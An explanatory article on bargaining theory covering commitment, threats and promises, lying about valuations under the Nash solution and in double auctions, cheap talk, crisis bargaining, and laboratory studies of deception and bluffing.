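# Bargaining with opponents who are only partly honest or partly predictable

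## Bargaining, commitment and the two ideal opponents

Bargaining is how two or more parties settle the division of something they can get only by agreeing. Economists call what they divide the surplus. If a seller would accept anything above $200,000 for a house and a buyer would pay up to $300,000, a sale creates a surplus of $100,000, and the price determines how much of it each gets. The disagreement point is what each side gets if they reach no deal; here the seller keeps the house and the buyer keeps the money. Wage talks, tariff negotiations and out-of-court settlements share this structure, and so does the standoff between two drivers who meet on a road wide enough for one.

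Most of the theory of bargaining comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In its simplest bargaining models, each side knows everything relevant about the other, they agree immediately, and nothing is wasted. Real negotiations often end in strikes, lawsuits or wars. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives incomplete information as a leading explanation, since a party that doesn't know how little the other would accept may make an offer that the other refuses. That party could ask its opponent and believe the answer, or predict what the opponent will do from its character and reasoning. Each method works perfectly only against an ideal opponent, and real opponents fall short of the ideal in several ways.

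### Two games with a surplus of 100

Two small games illustrate most of the ideas. In both, two parties divide a surplus of 100 in whole units, and each gets zero if they fail to agree.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split and a responder accepts or refuses it. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. In the Nash demand game, both parties write down their demands at the same time. Each gets what it asked for if the demands add up to 100 or less; otherwise, both get nothing.

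A best response is the choice that gives a party the highest payoff, given what the other party does. Against a demand of 70, for example, the best response is to demand 30. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which every strategy is a best response to the others. Myerson (2009) explains in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* why equilibria matter for prediction. If everybody believed a forecast that was not an equilibrium, at least one party would gain by departing from it, and the forecast would then be wrong.

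This test excludes little in the demand game. Any two demands that add up to exactly 100 form an equilibrium, whether they are 50 and 50, 70 and 30, or 99 and 1. Even the pair in which both parties demand 100 passes, because neither can gain by asking for less while the other asks for everything. In practice, a custom, a precedent or a round number may select one equilibrium, since anything that draws both parties' attention to one outcome can lead them to expect it and therefore to play it. Myerson credits this observation to the economist Thomas Schelling and counts it among the most important ideas in social theory.

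A mixed strategy is a random choice with set odds. Suppose two parties are dividing 100, and each demands 40 with probability two-thirds and 60 with probability one-third. Against such an opponent, a demand of 40 always succeeds. A demand of 60 succeeds two times in three, so it also brings 40 on average. No other demand does better, so the two random strategies form an equilibrium. This equilibrium is wasteful because one time in nine both parties demand 60 and get nothing, and four times in nine both demand 40 and leave 20 unclaimed. Myerson gives a harsher example, in which two people each decide whether to claim an asset worth 99, and each loses 1 if both claim it. In the random equilibrium, each claims it 99 times in 100, and the average gain is zero.

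Subgame perfection is stricter than Nash equilibrium because it requires strategies to be best responses from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches. Suppose the responder in the ultimatum game announces it will refuse anything below 80, and the proposer believes this and offers 80. Both are playing best responses, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if the proposer offered 20 instead, a responder who cares only about its own units would take the 20 rather than get nothing. A credible announcement is one the other side believes because the speaker would carry it out, so this one is not credible. Subgame perfection rules out such announcements, and the proposer therefore offers 1 and keeps 99 (assuming the responder turns down an offer of zero). Laboratory subjects behave quite differently, partly because they hold views about fairness, but the calculation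 gives a baseline.

### How binding oneself can help

The responder in that game suffers from its own freedom. If it really could not accept less than 80, it would get 80.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, reached this point through a puzzle. Suppose both sides know the range of deals that each would prefer to no deal. At any point in that range, at least one side would concede more rather than lose the deal, and the other side knows it. Each concedes only because it thinks the other will not, and this reasoning has no natural end. Schelling looked for the end in tactics, particularly the deliberate sacrifice of one's own freedom of choice, writing that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In 1993, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled having the idea in graduate school and then seeing it at work during five years of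 foreign-aid and military negotiations.

His best-known example is a house. It is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any price above $16,000 now costs him over $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. He has no need to bluff. He shows the seller the bet, and the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. (The seller might also pay the third party to cancel the bet, one of several ways in which a commitment can come undone.)

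A commitment is a step that removes or penalises some of one's own later options. Negotiators seldom commit themselves by placing bets, but Schelling described similar commitments. Union officials may persuade their members that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less than $2, so that the officials would lose their posts if they accepted $1.60. A government may send envoys whose instructions are based on a law that the legislature has no time to amend. In every case the other side has to see and understand the commitment, or the party that made it gives up flexibility and gains nothing.

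The penalty must also be large enough. If the responder in the ultimatum game signs a contract to pay a stranger 30 for accepting less than 80, the proposer will offer 31. The responder will accept, because it keeps 1 after paying the stranger and would get nothing by refusing, so the contract benefits only the stranger. If the penalty is 80, the responder would lose by accepting any offer below 80, and the proposer does best to give in. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, the book that grew out of the essay, makes the general point that a player who commits himself with too small a penalty only imposes a loss on himself.

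Schelling treats a successful commitment as equivalent to moving first. In the demand game, if one party fixes its demand at 80 in full view of the other, the other's best response is to demand 20. Economists call the committed party the Stackelberg leader, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied a firm that sets its output before its rival does. The follower sees the leader's choice and can only respond to it. The leader need not be the party that moves first under the rules. The responder in the ultimatum game moves second, but it leads if it has visibly bound itself before the proposer makes an offer. The leader still doesn't directly control the follower, who could refuse out of spite or by mistake.

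### Commitments, threats, promises and warnings

Commitments and threats are different moves with different requirements, though everyday speech uses the words loosely. An ordinary commitment fixes what a party will do, while a threat fixes how a party will react to something the other does, in a way the threatener would prefer not to carry out when the time comes. "I demand 80" is a commitment if the speaker can no longer lower the figure. "If you offer less than 80 I will refuse, and we will both get nothing" is a threat.

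A warning can use the same words as a threat, but the speaker would want to act on it anyway. In Schelling's example, telling a trespasser that one will call the police is a warning, while telling him that one will shoot is a threat. A responder who has another offer worth 30 is likewise giving a warning when it says it will turn down 20. To make a warning credible, the speaker only needs to prove a fact about its own interests. This can be hard, but a written outside offer would be enough.

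A threat needs something to back it up, because once it has failed, carrying it out is against the threatener's interests. The threatener could rely on a reputation that it would lose in later dealings, an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the punishment, or a situation from which it cannot retreat. Leaving room for judgment weakens the threat, because both sides know they will want an excuse not to carry it out. Schelling rejected the view, held by some game theorists, that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the threatened party more than the threatener. If the owner of a new car threatens to ram an old one and the other driver believes it, it does not matter that the new car would cost more to repair.

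A promise is a commitment to the other party, who can hold the speaker to it or release the speaker from it. People need promises whenever a deal leaves someone with an incentive to cheat. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly promise never to inform on him, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding. Likewise, a company benefits from being open to lawsuits, because nobody would lend to it otherwise. Enforcing a promise requires an authority that can punish a breach and a way to detect one. When both are missing, the parties may still trust each other if future dealings are worth more than the gain from cheating now. They can create that situation by splitting one large exchange into many small ones.

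Promises also differ from threats in that the speaker has to carry out a promise when it works and a threat when it fails. An oversized promise therefore makes the speaker give up more than necessary, while an oversized threat may require no sacrifice if nothing goes wrong. Some threats work only in combination with a promise. For example, a government that vows to hunt down every spy will get no confessions unless it also promises immunity to those who come forward.

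### The truthful opponent and the transparent opponent

Much of this reasoning relies on two ideal opponents. The truthful opponent makes only true statements and always keeps its commitments. The transparent opponent may say anything, but others can predict its actions without error, including how it would respond to each possible offer.

Schelling came close to describing the truthful opponent when he imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If a buyer and seller there each know what a house is worth to the other, the first to swear to a price wins. The buyer wins by saying "$16,000, cross my heart", unless the seller has already said "$19,000, cross my heart". But if they bargain by letter and each oath binds once signed, both may sign before either letter arrives. They are then stuck with incompatible demands and cannot make a sale,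 because neither can break the oath. People in this culture can still misstate what a house is worth to them before they invoke the oath, whereas the truthful opponent can only tell the truth or decline to answer.

Schelling described a thought experiment about the transparent opponent. Two bargainers are connected to machines that work like lie detectors, and both can see both meters while a pointer moves across the possible outcomes. One bargainer demands $60, but his blood pressure shows that his mind has settled on $40, and his partner can point this out. Schelling noted that nobody had carried out the experiment.

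Being readable can help or hurt responders in the ultimatum game, depending on what they will accept. As an illustration, suppose the proposer has 100 to divide and reads the responder perfectly. If the responder will accept any positive amount, the proposer offers 1 and keeps 99. If the responder will accept nothing below 80, the proposer can do no better than offer 80 and keep 20. The stubborn responder gains from being read because the proposer already knows its commitment. This makes it a Stackelberg leader without having to announce that commitment or prove it with a bet or a ceremony. If the proposer had mistaken it for a pliable responder and offered 1, both would have got nothing.

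A pliable responder, who would accept any positive offer, does better when the proposer cannot tell that it is pliable. Suppose the proposer thinks the responder is equally likely to accept any positive offer or to insist on at least 50. An offer of 1 succeeds half the time and is worth 49.5 to the proposer on average, while an offer of 50 always succeeds and leaves the proposer 50. The proposer therefore offers 50, and the pliable responder receives 49 more than it would have from a proposer who knew it was pliable.

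Schelling drew a related contrast between two kinds of game. When one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in chess or two-player poker, being anticipated never helps a player, and players randomise to prevent it. When the parties also share an interest, as when both would lose the surplus if they failed to agree, a player often wants the other to anticipate its move correctly. Being able to read an opponent can even be a disadvantage. A party that cannot receive messages cannot learn of its opponent's commitment, so the commitment cannot deter it. If the opponent knows this, it has a reason not to commit at all.

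### Honesty and predictability

The two ideals differ because a party can be honest without being predictable, and vice versa. A party is honest to the extent that what it says matches its true preferences or intentions, and predictable to the extent that what it does matches an observer's forecasts.

A negotiator who says she cannot sign for less than 60, and never does, is both honest and predictable. A buyer who always understates his top price by 20 is a predictable liar, and a seller who knows the habit can add 20 to get the right figure. Schelling's bargainer with the telltale blood pressure is another, since his opponent can learn from the meter what his demand was meant to hide.

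An honest but erratic partner causes the opposite problem. At breakfast she sincerely says that she will accept 40, but by noon she has changed her mind and refuses. She did not lie, yet anyone who relied on her statement has lost the deal. Someone can also be honest and unpredictable on purpose. If a threatener truthfully announces a one-in-four chance of punishment, nobody can predict whether a particular act of defiance will be punished. Schelling considers a threat that the speaker will carry out only with some probability π. If the threatened party gains 1 from unpunished defiance, loses X if punished, and gets zero from complying, the threat deters whenever π is greater than 1/(1 + X). With X equal to 4, any chance above one in five is enough. A threatener might prefer such a threat because it does less damage on average if it fails to deter.

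A haggler who invents his figures and settles on a whim is neither honest nor predictable. His opponent can learn nothing from what he says and little from how he has bargained before.

### Where the ideals can fail

Claims about preferences may be false, as when a buyer lies about his income or about what the house is worth to him. Claims about intentions are harder to classify as true or false. Schelling describes a buyer who would pay twenty, and whose seller knows it, but who says he is firmly resolved not to go above sixteen. If the seller gives in, it is unclear whether the buyer fooled him or told him the truth. The buyer himself may not have known what he would have done if the seller had refused.

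A commitment can be weak as well as false. Schelling observed that often neither party knows exactly how strong a commitment is, and that outside the imaginary culture he described, most ways of making one are ambiguous or only occasionally available. Even a strong commitment can go unseen or arrive too late. An observer may also have only partial knowledge of how the opponent decides. It may misjudge what the opponent values, overlook the opponent's capacity for error, or need to use resources running a model of the opponent first.

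## Lying about what a deal is worth

Dividing a surplus by a rule requires knowing what each party would gain from each possible deal. Usually only the parties know this, and each may do better by giving a false figure. The benefit of lying depends on what the liar knows about the other side and on whether anyone can check the claim.

### The Nash bargaining solution and a liar who knows his partner

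The best-known rule is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950. It uses utilities, which are numbers measuring how much a party values each outcome. The solution is the feasible deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains, (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂), where u₁ and u₂ are their utilities from the deal and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities from no deal, called the disagreement point. Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions: it never chooses a deal when both parties would prefer another feasible one, it treats parties in identical positions identically, its choice does not depend on the units used to measure each party's utility, and removing deals it would not have chosen does not change its choice.

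The seller would accept as little as $200,000 for the house, and the buyer values it at $300,000. If both care only about money, the product of their gains at price P is (P − 200,000) × (300,000 − P). This is largest at $250,000, where each gains $50,000.

Now suppose the buyer knows the seller's limit, the seller reports it honestly, and the buyer says the house is worth only $220,000 to him. The rule sets the price at $210,000, and he gains $90,000. If he says $202,000, he pays $201,000. The price is always halfway between $200,000 and whatever he claims, regardless of what the house is really worth to him, so he can obtain any price P above $200,000 by claiming a value of 2P − 200,000.

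Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, argued that liars can exploit any bargaining system in some situations, even if something outside the parties' control fixes the disagreement point (what each party gets without a deal). If the rule would select an outcome for a partner with some possible set of preferences, a liar who wants that outcome only has to claim those preferences. Under the Nash solution, this works for every deal that leaves both sides better off than at the disagreement point, so the honest party can count on little more than it would have had with no deal. Armstrong had also proposed a rule under which a party can end up below its disagreement point, and that rule gives a liar slightly more room to exploit the other party.

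The argument is hard to fault if its premises hold, so its importance depends on how often they do. It assumes that the parties have already agreed on a rule that uses only their utilities and the disagreement point. It also assumes that one party is honest, that the other knows the honest party's preferences, and that nobody can check the liar's claims. Each of Armstrong's suggested remedies removes one of these premises or changes the rule.

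One remedy is for a party to inspect its partner's history, reactions or internal workings, and refuse to deal with anyone who is hard to assess. Even a rough inspection helps. If the seller can establish the buyer's value to within $20,000, the lowest value the buyer can claim without being caught is $280,000. The price is then $240,000, so the lie costs the seller $10,000 instead of nearly $50,000.

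Dealing with many partners also makes lying harder, because a lie that suits one may not suit another. Suppose a buyer wants five similar plots of land, each worth $300,000 to him, and the five owners will accept no less than $200,000, $220,000, $240,000, $260,000 and $280,000. Each price is set halfway between the owner's minimum and the value the buyer claims. If he knows the minimums and can tell each owner a different story, he pays each the minimum and gains $300,000 in all. If the owners compare notes, he has to claim the same value to everyone. His best claim is then $260,000, which loses him the most expensive plot and gains him $220,000 on the other four. Telling the truth would have gained him $150,000, so he still lies, but by less.

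Random dictatorship replaces the bargaining rule with a coin toss, and the winner decides everything. A party's report matters only if he wins, and then he wants his real preferences to count. Nobody can gain by lying, so the rule is called strategyproof. But it can miss good compromises. Suppose two friends are choosing a holiday. Each rates their own favourite at 10 and the other's at 0, and both rate a third place at 8. A coin toss gives each friend 5 on average, while the Nash solution picks the third place and gives each 8. Armstrong thought that the only strategyproof rules seemed to be variants of random dictatorship, and that a rule becomes more open to lies as it captures more of the gains from trade. The first claim is too strong if a rule is allowed to miss some good deals. A fixed price that both sides can only accept or refuse is also strategyproof, because neither can change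 the price.

The honest party can also hide its own preferences, which makes lying riskier. A buyer who does not know the lowest price the seller will accept may claim to value the house at less than that and fail to get it. Armstrong left open how exploitable a bargaining rule is when both sides hide their preferences, but economists had already answered this question for simple trades.

### When neither side knows the other's value

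*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses a double auction, in which a buyer and a seller submit sealed offers at the same time. They trade if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, and in the most studied version the price is halfway between the two offers. Suppose the good is worth v to the buyer and costs the seller c, where v and c are independent and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each party knows only its own number.

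If both were honest, they would trade whenever v exceeded c. But a buyer who expects honest asks would do better to bid below his value, since a lower bid reduces the price in every trade that still goes through. The cost is that he loses some trades. To find where these effects balance, suppose the seller's asks are spread evenly upwards from some lowest ask a. A buyer who bids b trades with a probability proportional to b − a. The asks he beats average (a + b)/2, so he pays (3b + a)/4 on average. His expected gain is therefore proportional to

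(b − a) × (v − (3b + a)/4),

which is largest when b = 2v/3 + a/3. By the same reasoning, a seller who faces evenly spread bids with a highest bid of h should ask 2c/3 + h/3.

The lowest ask comes from a seller with a cost of zero, so a = h/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer with a value of 1, so h = 2/3 + a/3. Solving these gives a = 1/4 and h = 3/4. The buyer therefore bids 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4. Each strategy is a best response to the other, and together they form the linear equilibrium. The bid reaches the ask only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. For example, a buyer with a value of 0.6 and a seller with a cost of 0.4 submit about 0.48 and 0.52, so they don't trade.

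If the buyer and seller traded whenever v exceeded c, the average gain would be 1/6. The surplus d has density 1 − d, so the average gain in the linear equilibrium is the integral of d(1 − d) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, or about 84% of what was possible. Shading prevents 7 in every 16 worthwhile trades, but these are the ones with the smallest gains. A fixed price of 1/2, which gives nobody a reason to lie, yields an average gain of 1/8, or 75% of what was possible.

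Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under certain assumptions, no procedure leads a buyer and a seller to trade exactly when trade would benefit them. The theorem applies to one buyer and one seller of a single indivisible good, who care only about their expected gains in money. Each privately knows their own value for the good. The two values are independent and can fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges, so neither party can be sure that a worthwhile trade exists. Both take part voluntarily, and no outsider pays a subsidy. Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that in the uniform case no procedure produces a higher expected total gain than the linear equilibrium's 9/64.

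The need for a subsidy shows why the theorem holds. A buyer has no reason to lie if his report cannot affect the price he pays, and a seller has no reason to lie if her report cannot affect the price she receives. So one could charge the buyer the seller's reported cost, c, and pay the seller the buyer's reported value, v. Both would then be honest and every good trade would happen, but someone else would have to cover the difference, v − c, on each trade. With uniform values this subsidy averages 1/6, which is the whole gain from trade.

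*Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) extends the theorem to traders who follow each other's reasoning for only a limited number of steps, provided the procedure gives them no incentive to lie. The theorem does depend on the assumption of continuous ranges. *(In)efficiency in private value bargaining with naive players* (Possajennikov and Saran, 2023) studies a double auction in which the seller's cost is either 10 or 70 and the buyer's value is either 30 or 90. This auction has a fully efficient equilibrium, in which the low-cost seller and the low-value buyer both name 30, the high-cost seller and the high-value buyer both name 70, and every worthwhile trade takes place.

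### Adding some honest traders

Some honesty can bring back some of the missing gains, though they may not go to the honest party. Suppose that in the earlier uniform double auction the seller always asks her true cost and the buyer knows this. The lowest ask is now zero, so he bids 2v/3. The same formulas give the following average gains.

| | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
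| Both strategic | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.141 |
| Strategic buyer, honest seller | 0.111 | 0.037 | 0.148 |
| Both honest | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.167 |

The seller's honesty raises the total slightly and cuts her own share almost in half.

Rene Saran's *Bilateral trading with naive traders* (2011) examines markets in which some traders are naive, meaning that they always reveal their true values, and nobody can tell in advance which ones they are. Someone designing a trading procedure for such a market can use the naive traders' gains to subsidise additional trades between strategic ones. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that no money is available for such subsidies. To get as close to full efficiency as possible, the designer has to take everything the naive traders would have gained. Saran found that if the procedure is fixed, adding naive traders could either raise or lower efficiency.

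Possajennikov and Saran's example with two costs and two values shows how honesty could do harm. In the efficient equilibrium, the buyer with a value of 30 bids 30 and gains nothing when the seller also asks 30. He has no better option if all sellers are strategic, but if there is any chance of meeting a naive seller who asks 10, he can profit by bidding less than 30. For the same reason, the high-cost seller asks more than 70. The efficient equilibrium therefore disappears, however small the proportion of naive traders.

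They tested this by having people trade with each other and sometimes with a computer that always named its true value. The subjects knew about the computer but not when they were trading with it. Efficiency did not fall, and in some settings it rose, because the computer traded honestly while the human subjects shaded about as much as before. The subjects had not settled on the fully efficient equilibrium even without the computer, and they mostly adjusted towards whatever had worked for them in earlier rounds. This suggests the harm is a theoretical possibility that depends on traders being better coordinated than these were. Shading may also be partly habit. In *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, decision makers kept shading their bids even when honesty was the best strategy whatever the other side did.

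Naive traders have a clearer effect if everyone can talk before bidding. *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining* (Saran, 2009) includes a small proportion of naive traders, who always state their true value and say they are keen to trade. Strategic traders use the conversation to claim a tougher position, which pushes the honest traders into a weaker one. But exaggerating too much could lose a strategic trader a profitable deal with an honest one, so strategic traders exaggerate less. Saran showed that any positive proportion of honest traders raises efficiency above the Myerson–Satterthwaite bound. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that everyone lies when it benefits them.

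### Lies that cost something and talk that costs nothing

Honesty may also be a matter of degree. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009), the economist Navin Kartik assumed that every speaker suffers a loss from lying, and that the loss grows with the size of the lie. The result is inflated language, in which almost everyone claims to be better than they are and listeners discount what they hear.

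Sellers can keep inflating their claims even when buyers see through them. Suppose a seller gains one unit for every unit by which she raises the buyer's estimate of her product, and exaggerating by x brings discomfort or risk equivalent to losing x²/40 units. She benefits from exaggerating more until x reaches 20. If the buyer knows this, he subtracts 20 from her claim and arrives at the truth, so she gains nothing and still loses the equivalent of 10 units. She cannot stop, because the buyer would also subtract 20 from a truthful claim. This example ignores the limits of the scale, which matter in Kartik's model. Speakers near the top run out of higher claims and end up making the same ones, so listeners cannot tell them apart. How much listeners learn about other speakers depends on how much discomfort or risk lying brings.

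Cheap talk does not directly affect payoffs, binds no one and cannot be checked. Crawford (1998) explains in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* when it can still inform the listener. If the speaker's and listener's interests are completely opposed, the listener should ignore every message. If their interests are close but not identical, the speaker can credibly give a vague answer, such as the range in which the truth lies, but has no reason to give an exact one.

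A buyer and a seller disagree about the price but may both want a deal. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, used this to show that talk can affect a double auction even if everyone is willing to lie. Before bidding, each party says whether it is keen to trade, and if neither claims to be keen, they break off. Claiming to be keen weakens a party's position on price but makes it more likely that negotiations will continue. A buyer with a high value would lose the most if they stopped, so he admits that he is keen, while a buyer with a modest value says he is not, to get a better price. What a buyer says therefore reveals something about his value. But the Myerson–Satterthwaite bound also covers procedures with talk, so for purely strategic traders with uniform values the average gain still cannot exceed 9/64.

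*How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002) reports double auctions in which buyers and sellers had private values. Before making offers, some pairs exchanged written messages, some met face to face, and others could not communicate. In experiments without communication, subjects typically come close to the linear equilibrium, which captures about 84% of the possible gains. Pairs who could communicate did better than any equilibrium allows, especially if they met in person. *Dyadic processes of disclosure and reciprocity in bargaining* (McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman) reports a related study with the same three conditions, in which communication also helped bargainers do better than economic theory predicts.

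Valley and colleagues traced the improvement to pairs who agreed on a single price that reflected both their values and then each submitted it. The buyer at 0.6 and the seller at 0.4 could trade this way by both submitting 0.5. Once they have agreed on such a price, neither gains by submitting a different one. Standard theory cannot explain how they find it, since each would gain by lying about their value in the conversation beforehand. Crawford, discussing an earlier version of the study, reported its conclusion that talk may not be cheap. Saran's honest minority and Kartik's lying costs could each explain the result, and the efficiency figures alone are not enough to distinguish between them.

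Field evidence also suggests that talking helps bargainers reach a deal. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) studied what happened when an online marketplace let its users send messages while bargaining. Negotiations there typically succeeded 44% of the time. Using messages made people eight percentage points more likely to trade, and the effect grew over the first four weeks, perhaps because people needed time to learn to use the feature.

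### Lying about the willingness to fight

When bargaining fails, a buyer and seller lose the gains from trade, and states may go to war. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational leaders ever fight, given that war is costly and some settlement would almost always be better for both sides. One of his answers was that each side has private information about its strength or its resolve (how much cost it would bear rather than concede) and an incentive to misrepresent it.

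*Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) describes the standard version of his model. Country 1 demands a share of a disputed resource, and country 2 accepts or fights. Suppose the resource is worth 100, each country would win a war half the time, and country 1's cost of war is 10. Country 2's cost is either 10 or 30, and only country 2 knows which.

If country 2's cost is 10, war is worth 40 to it, so it will accept any demand up to 60. If its cost is 30, war is worth 20, and it will accept any demand up to 80. Country 1 can safely demand 60. Or it can demand 80, which succeeds against the high-cost opponent but starts a war with the low-cost one, and that war is worth only 40 to country 1. Demanding 80 is better on average if the chance of a high-cost opponent is more than one-half. In general, that chance has to exceed (cL + c₁)/(cH + c₁), where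 c₁ is country 1's cost and cL and cH are the low and high costs of country 2. If the chance is 60%, demanding 80 brings country 1 an average of 64, so it makes that demand and war follows 40% of the time.

A truthful opponent could prevent this war by stating its cost of fighting. In the model, a low-cost country 2 would truthfully say that it is ready to fight. But a high-cost country 2 would say the same, because being believed would lower country 1's demand from 80 to 60. Country 1 therefore learns nothing from the statement.

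Further bargaining may not help either. A seller can sometimes sort buyers by starting with a high price and lowering it over time, because those who value the good most are least willing to wait. Fey and colleagues point out that this sorting fails in a crisis, where the private information is about the value of disagreement. A given settlement is worth the same to country 2 whether its war costs are high or low, so if a better offer were sure to follow a refusal, even a country with high war costs would refuse the first offer.

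Robert Powell objected that this explanation of war fits long wars poorly, since each side should soon learn from the fighting how strong the other is. Hein Goemans answered part of that objection by arguing that leaders still have reasons to misrepresent their strength and resolve during a war, because they have to negotiate its end and may want to influence whether other states join.

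## Threats and promises from speakers who are honest only some of the time

A country that says its war costs are low is making a true or false claim about the present. If it adds that it will fight rather than give way, it is announcing what it will do later, as anyone who makes a threat or promise does. Listeners cannot check such announcements right away, so they have to judge how often people who make them follow through.

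### When a threat is worth believing

Suppose the responder in an ultimatum game over 100 units says "I refuse less than 40" before the proposer makes an offer. A share h of the responders who say this mean it, and the rest are bluffing and would accept 1.

The proposer has two sensible offers. An offer of 40 always succeeds and leaves the proposer 60. An offer of 1 succeeds only against a bluffer, so it is worth 99 × (1 − h) on average. (Anything in between gives a bluffer more than necessary, and a sincere responder would still refuse it.) The proposer therefore concedes when

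60 ≥ 99(1 − h),

which means that h has to be at least 39/99, or about 0.39.

A threat can therefore work even if most of the people who make it are lying. If half of them mean it, the proposer offers everyone 40, including the bluffers. If only 30% mean it, the proposer offers everyone 1. The bluffers accept, but the sincere responders refuse and get nothing, even though they and the proposer would both have preferred a 60–40 split.

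The required share rises with the size of the demand. A threat to refuse less than D works if h is at least (D − 1)/99, which is about 0.19 for a demand of 20 and 0.80 for a demand of 80. A bluffer who expects some doubt should therefore ask for less. People seem to adjust their lies in this way. Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, found that people fitted the size of their lies to what their listener would find plausible, even when they knew that the listener's beliefs were wrong.

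### When bluffing has a cost

So far h has been fixed. But if the threat gets a responder 40, every responder has a reason to make it. If it costs nothing to make and everyone makes it, h falls to the share of all responders who really would refuse. If that share is 0.2, the proposer ignores the threat.

Now suppose that bluffing carries a penalty equivalent to losing 13 units, perhaps from guilt or the risk of exposure. The same kind of penalty for lying limits exaggeration about what a deal is worth. Sincere responders face no penalty, and all of them make the threat.

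The others cannot all bluff in equilibrium, because the proposer would then offer 1 and each bluffer would end up with 1 − 13 = −12. They cannot all stay silent either, because the proposer would then believe every threat and a single bluffer would gain 40 − 13 = 27. So some of them bluff, and the proposer concedes some of the time.

Let b be the share of the others who bluff. The proposer is willing to randomise only if both offers are equally good, which requires exactly 39/99 of the threats to be sincere:

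0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8b) = 39/99.

This gives b = 5/13, or about 38%. Let q be the probability that the proposer concedes to a threat. A bluffer gets 40q + (1 − q) − 13 on average, and a responder who stays silent gets 1. These are equal when 39q = 13, so the proposer concedes to a third of threats.

Only the sincere responders benefit from being able to make threats. If nobody could speak, the proposer would offer everyone 1 and make 79.2 on average, the same as he makes here. The bluffers average 1 after paying for their lies, the same as if they had stayed silent. The sincere responders would get nothing without the threat, but with it they get 40 one time in three. Failed deals fall from 20% of all encounters to about 13%.

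Bluffing would be just as common if it lowered the bluffer's payoff by 26 instead of 13. The proposer would concede to two-thirds of threats instead of one-third, and 38% of the others would still bluff, because that figure depends only on the proposer's payoffs. Bluffing would stop only if the loss exceeded 39. Counting bluffs could therefore badly mislead someone trying to measure how much people dislike lying.

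### Attackers who announce their target

Everyone in that equilibrium knows the odds and reasons perfectly. Crawford's *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003) dropped this assumption for some players. The paper starts from D-Day in 1944, when the Allies feinted at Calais and landed in Normandy. Standard theory has trouble explaining such a feint, because enemies with completely opposed interests should ignore each other's cheap talk.

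In Crawford's model, some attackers always tell the truth about their target and others always lie. Some defenders always believe what they hear, and others always assume the opposite. The remaining players on both sides are sophisticated, meaning they know how common each habit is and choose the best response.

A version with invented numbers shows how a feint can work. An unopposed landing is worth 2 to the attacker at Calais and 1 in Normandy. An opposed landing is worth nothing, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. Of the attackers, 40% are truth-tellers, 40% are liars and 20% are sophisticated. Liars expect the defender to believe them, while truth-tellers expect to be disbelieved. Both types think their message will leave their target undefended, so they attack Calais, where a landing is worth more.

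A sophisticated defender who hears "Normandy" knows that the speaker is probably a liar who will attack Calais. If he hears "Calais", the speaker may be a truth-teller who will attack there or a sophisticated attacker who will land in Normandy. Truth-tellers are twice as common as sophisticated attackers, and losing Calais is twice as bad as losing Normandy, so the defender should protect Calais whatever he hears.

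A sophisticated attacker can work this out, so he says "Calais" and lands in Normandy. This feint succeeds against both sophisticated defenders and those who believe him. If half of all defenders are sophisticated, 30% always believe him and 20% always disbelieve him, the feint is worth 0.8 on average, and no other plan is worth more than 0.7.

The sophisticated defender in this example protects the wrong beach, but he made the best available bet and happened to meet an unusual attacker. Crawford describes the rational players in such equilibria as exploiting the others without being fooled themselves. The feint works on a sophisticated defender only because enough attackers really do go to Calais. If more than half of the attackers were sophisticated, and the rest were still evenly divided between truth-tellers and liars, protecting Calais after hearing "Calais" would no longer be the best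 response to a feint. Sophisticated players on both sides would then have to randomise, and Crawford found that their random choices in such cases also protect the less sophisticated players from exploitation.

### Threats and lies in the laboratory

Bargaining experiments show that people respond to threats they have good reason to doubt. Croson, Boles and Murnighan (2003), in *Cheap talk in bargaining experiments*, ran ultimatum games in which each side knew something the other did not. Players could lie about this information or make threats they would have no reason to carry out. Their opponents might later discover a deception and punish it. Both lies and threats affected what people offered and accepted, in the short and long run.

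The threshold of 0.39 suggests one reason for this. Proposers who think two in five threats are sincere should give in to every threat, and people do often refuse low offers in ultimatum games. But overly trusting proposers would produce much the same result, so it does not prove that proposers judged the odds correctly.

The risk of exposure affects how much people lie. Boles, Croson and Murnighan found in an earlier experiment (*Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining*) that proposers and responders used deceptive strategies about equally often, although proposers told more outright lies. Both deceived more when their private information would never be revealed, and proposers deceived most when they had the most to gain. In *Lying about the price?* (Anbarci, Feltovich and Gürdal, 2014), the proposer could lie about the size of an offer, and the responder did not always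 see the actual offer. Proposers exaggerated less when the responder was more likely to see it.

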